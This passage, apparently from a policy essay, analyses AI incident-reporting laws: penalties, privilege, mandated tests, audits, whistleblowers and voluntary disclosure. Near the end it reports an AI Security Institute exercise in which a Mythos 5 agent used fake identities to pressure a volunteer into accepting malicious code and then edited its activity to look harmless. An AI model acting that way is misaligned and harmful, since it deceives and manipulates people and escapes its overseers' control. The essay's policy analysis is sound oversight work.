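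These are maximum penalties, and regulators often settle for far less. DuPont paid at most 5.6 per cent of the potential penalty for withholding its blood data. If the Secretary of Commerce settled an H.R. 9477 case for the same share, the $360 million would fall to about $20 million, and the developer in the example would be better off hiding its finding. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider the violation's seriousness and duration, the developer's degree of blame and any good-faith attempt to comply, but there is no minimum penalty.

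Daily penalties also discourage a developer that has missed the deadline from coming forward. After 100 days of silence, it could owe $200 million under H.R. 9477 if it reported, so it might decide to stay silent and hope officials don't find out. EPA's partial amnesty eased a similar problem, and an AI law could permanently offer a much lower penalty to developers that report late but before officials start asking.

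None of these penalties gives a developer a reason to test. Suppose a developer thinks a test has a 30 per cent chance of revealing something reportable. With the $1 million penalty, it would hide a bad result at an expected cost of $10.2 million, so testing adds about $3 million to its expected costs. Under H.R. 9477, it would report the result at a cost of $50 million, so testing adds $15 million. With the stronger penalty, a developer that tests would report honestly, but testing is about five times as expensive.

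### What lawyers keep out of writing

A developer's chance of being caught depends on whether it has written anything down. After a data breach, companies often hire lawyers to run the investigation, because American courts generally let a company keep private its communications with its lawyers and with experts the lawyers hire. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators to learn how this affects what companies record (*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023).

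None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged breach investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Discouraging written reports became more common after 2020, when a court made the bank Capital One hand over a report on its breach.

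Many lawyers also discouraged written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, customers can use the list against it after the next breach. Some lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the company's security had been good. The written record of breaches is therefore skewed towards favourable findings, much as voluntary disclosure is in Polinsky and Shavell's theory.

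Schwarcz and colleagues can't say how widespread these practices are, because they chose interviewees for their expertise rather than at random. But the investigators gave plausible reasons to think the practices weaken security. A company's own engineers may never learn exactly how the thief got in, and gaps in the investigation go unnoticed.

Managers may also withhold bad news. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024) found in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws* that the risk of a sudden crash in a company's share price rose after states adopted these laws. They attribute this to managers withholding other bad news, which later comes out all at once, because they fear how investors will react to a compulsory breach notice.

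An AI developer could adopt the same habits by having its lawyers commission the riskiest tests and hear the results by telephone. To prevent this in data breach investigations, Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law protect investigators' work whether or not a lawyer was involved, and that companies in return disclose specific technical evidence. For AI, that evidence should include a written record of every required test, with the date, the model version, the tools it had and the full result. A developer could then keep its lawyers' opinions private, but it would have to disclose that its model had broken into the replica water plant.

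### Requiring the tests

The most direct remedy is to make developers test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if officials could perfectly control how much companies test, a duty to disclose would be desirable, because it could no longer discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that AI laws give developers a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if developers have to report only what the assessments reveal and no rule says how thorough they must be.

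But officials can never control testing perfectly. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must run a 30-minute flame test, but don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous. An AI developer could likewise run only the required tests and avoid those whose results would be most likely to worry officials.

Even so, a list would be much better than H.R. 9477, which requires no testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce could use the minimum requirements for safety frameworks to name the tests and set how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and whether its safeguards are off. Without such details, a developer could give the model ten attempts with poor tools and record that it failed.

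Developers should have to run these tests before their staff start using a model widely, again before release, and after any major change. If they also had to send officials every result, good or bad, filing a report would no longer single out a company as having a problem. For a similar reason, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports. That would suit minor findings, but officials need to know which company developed a model that can attack a water plant.

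### Outside audits

An outside auditor makes a hidden result more likely to be discovered. In the $50 million example, raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 per cent cuts the sanction needed from $200 million to $50 million.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor every year and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer and auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and payment couldn't depend on the result. But the auditor would judge only whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, so a developer whose framework required very few tests could pass while knowing little about its models.

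The licensed verifier that a very large developer must hire would also judge whether the safety practices themselves were good enough. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. This is the closest the Act comes to a capability trigger, but the duty falls on the verifier, and the developer could delay a report by being slow to share a test result.

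Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, who may want to keep them as customers. The Act would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A merely careless verifier would therefore face little risk of liability. It could still lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice.

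H.R. 9477 would let the Secretary of Commerce inspect a developer's records and make staff testify under oath. It doesn't require regular audits, so officials would need some reason to investigate.

### Protecting staff who speak up

An employee may be the only person who can tell officials that a developer has hidden a test result. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, if those employees work on the most severe safety risks. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. H.R. 9477 has no whistleblower protection, so an evaluator who reported a developer for ignoring the bill's seven-day deadline would have to rely on other laws for protection against being fired.

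A whistleblower can also reveal that managers cancelled a test because they feared the result. But that helps officials only if the law required the test. If it didn't, the employee has risked their career to report something the company was allowed to do.

Legal protection should also cover contractors and outside evaluators, who run many of the tests for the most worrying capabilities. A developer can punish them for reporting a dangerous result by not hiring them again. A law can't easily stop that, but it can void any contract term that forbids them from telling officials about the result.

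### Limits on how officials can use a report

The remaining remedy is to make reporting cheaper. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, every $1 million a legislature cuts from the cost of disclosure reduces the sanction needed by $4 million.

H.R. 9477 tries to do this with a use restriction. Nobody could use a developer's report, or anything the developer created solely to prepare it, as evidence against that developer in a civil or criminal case or before an agency. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

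The bill makes three exceptions. Officials may use a report to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and they may use it to enforce the reporting duty. The developer also remains liable for anything somebody can prove it did using information obtained independently of the report.

The main objection is that this shields negligence. Suppose the developer whose staff left a filter out of date for six weeks reports the lapse, and people poisoned in a resulting attack on a water plant sue the company. They can't use the report, and they may not know it exists, because the bill exempts it from public records laws. They could still ask a court for the developer's maintenance logs, which it would have kept anyway, but they would have to know what to ask for.

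The third exception only partly solves the problem because the bill doesn't define "independently." If a state attorney general reads about the filter in a report and then demands the logs, the developer could argue that the attorney general can't use them because the report led to them. Drafters should state that officials can always use ordinary business records, however they learned of them.

The ban on using reports "to regulate" a developer is a bigger mistake. It is hard to reconcile with the first exception, because restricting a dangerous model is both a way to prevent a risk and a form of regulation. If Congress added H.R. 9477's capability trigger to the FRONTIER Act, a developer could cite the ban to challenge an emergency order based on its own report. The ban should cover only fines and lawsuits.

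Even a generous restriction removes only part of the cost. If $20 million of the $50 million came from lawsuits and $30 million from the delayed launch, the restriction could save the developer at most $20 million. Making reporting worthwhile would still take a sanction of $120 million.

### Aviation's narrower protection

American aviation offers pilots much more limited protection. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

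The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created a confidential reporting system for near misses and similar problems, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots who lacked the competence to fly.

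The system protects people who make honest mistakes without excusing recklessness, and it leaves victims free to sue. It also separates the agency that receives the reports from the one that punishes people. H.R. 9477 would have the Secretary of Commerce do both.

An AI law could adapt the aviation rule by waiving penalties for a developer that misjudged whether a finding was reportable and corrected the error promptly. It should not waive them for a developer that released a model knowing it was dangerous. The comparison isn't exact, because the aviation system protects individuals, who have careers to lose, while an AI reporting law mostly deals with companies. But the rule could apply almost unchanged to an engineer whose mistake lets a model out of its sandbox.

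### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

AI developers already disclose a lot without a specific reporting duty. They publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. That was alarming, but in cybersecurity a dangerous ability is also a selling point. A better test of voluntary disclosure would be whether a developer published an equally alarming result about pathogens in a model it hoped to release the next week.

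Some companies have also searched for problems themselves. Anthropic searched its past test transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. The search found no others of similar or worse severity. No reporting law required this search, but Anthropic also decided what to search for and which incidents were serious enough to describe.

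Companies could share such findings with one another. Researchers cited by Laube and Böhme found that companies readily share security information when their data is complementary, but not when it is interchangeable. Frontier models are close to interchangeable for an attacker, who needs only one that works. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect rival developers to share their worst findings, especially since each can benefit from the others' warnings without contributing any.

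An incident in Britain shows how well voluntary disclosure can work. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks. The institute connected the models to the internet so they could download tools, and switched off their cyber safeguards. In ten runs, agents did things to real people or organisations that nobody had asked them to do. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

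In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project, created fake identities and used them to pressure one volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and the institute has found no evidence of harm.

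On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected. It had made the incident public by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported on it. The institute admitted that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe the task was impossible within the rules, and that it had no live monitoring designed for the exercise. On 23 October, it published a follow-up study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

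The institute doesn't sell models, so it lost no customers and delayed no launch by disclosing the incident. Its disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with $50 million at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were responsible, probably had no duty to report the incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the agents deceived strangers instead of their developers. H.R. 9477 would probably have required both companies to report it once they knew, since the exercise was not designed to make agents attack real people.

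Voluntary disclosure can also put companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a developer that offers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage, and companies could still publish more than the law required. The law should also let outside evaluators such as the institute report dangerous results directly to officials, so that officials don't have to rely on a developer whose launch the results might delay.
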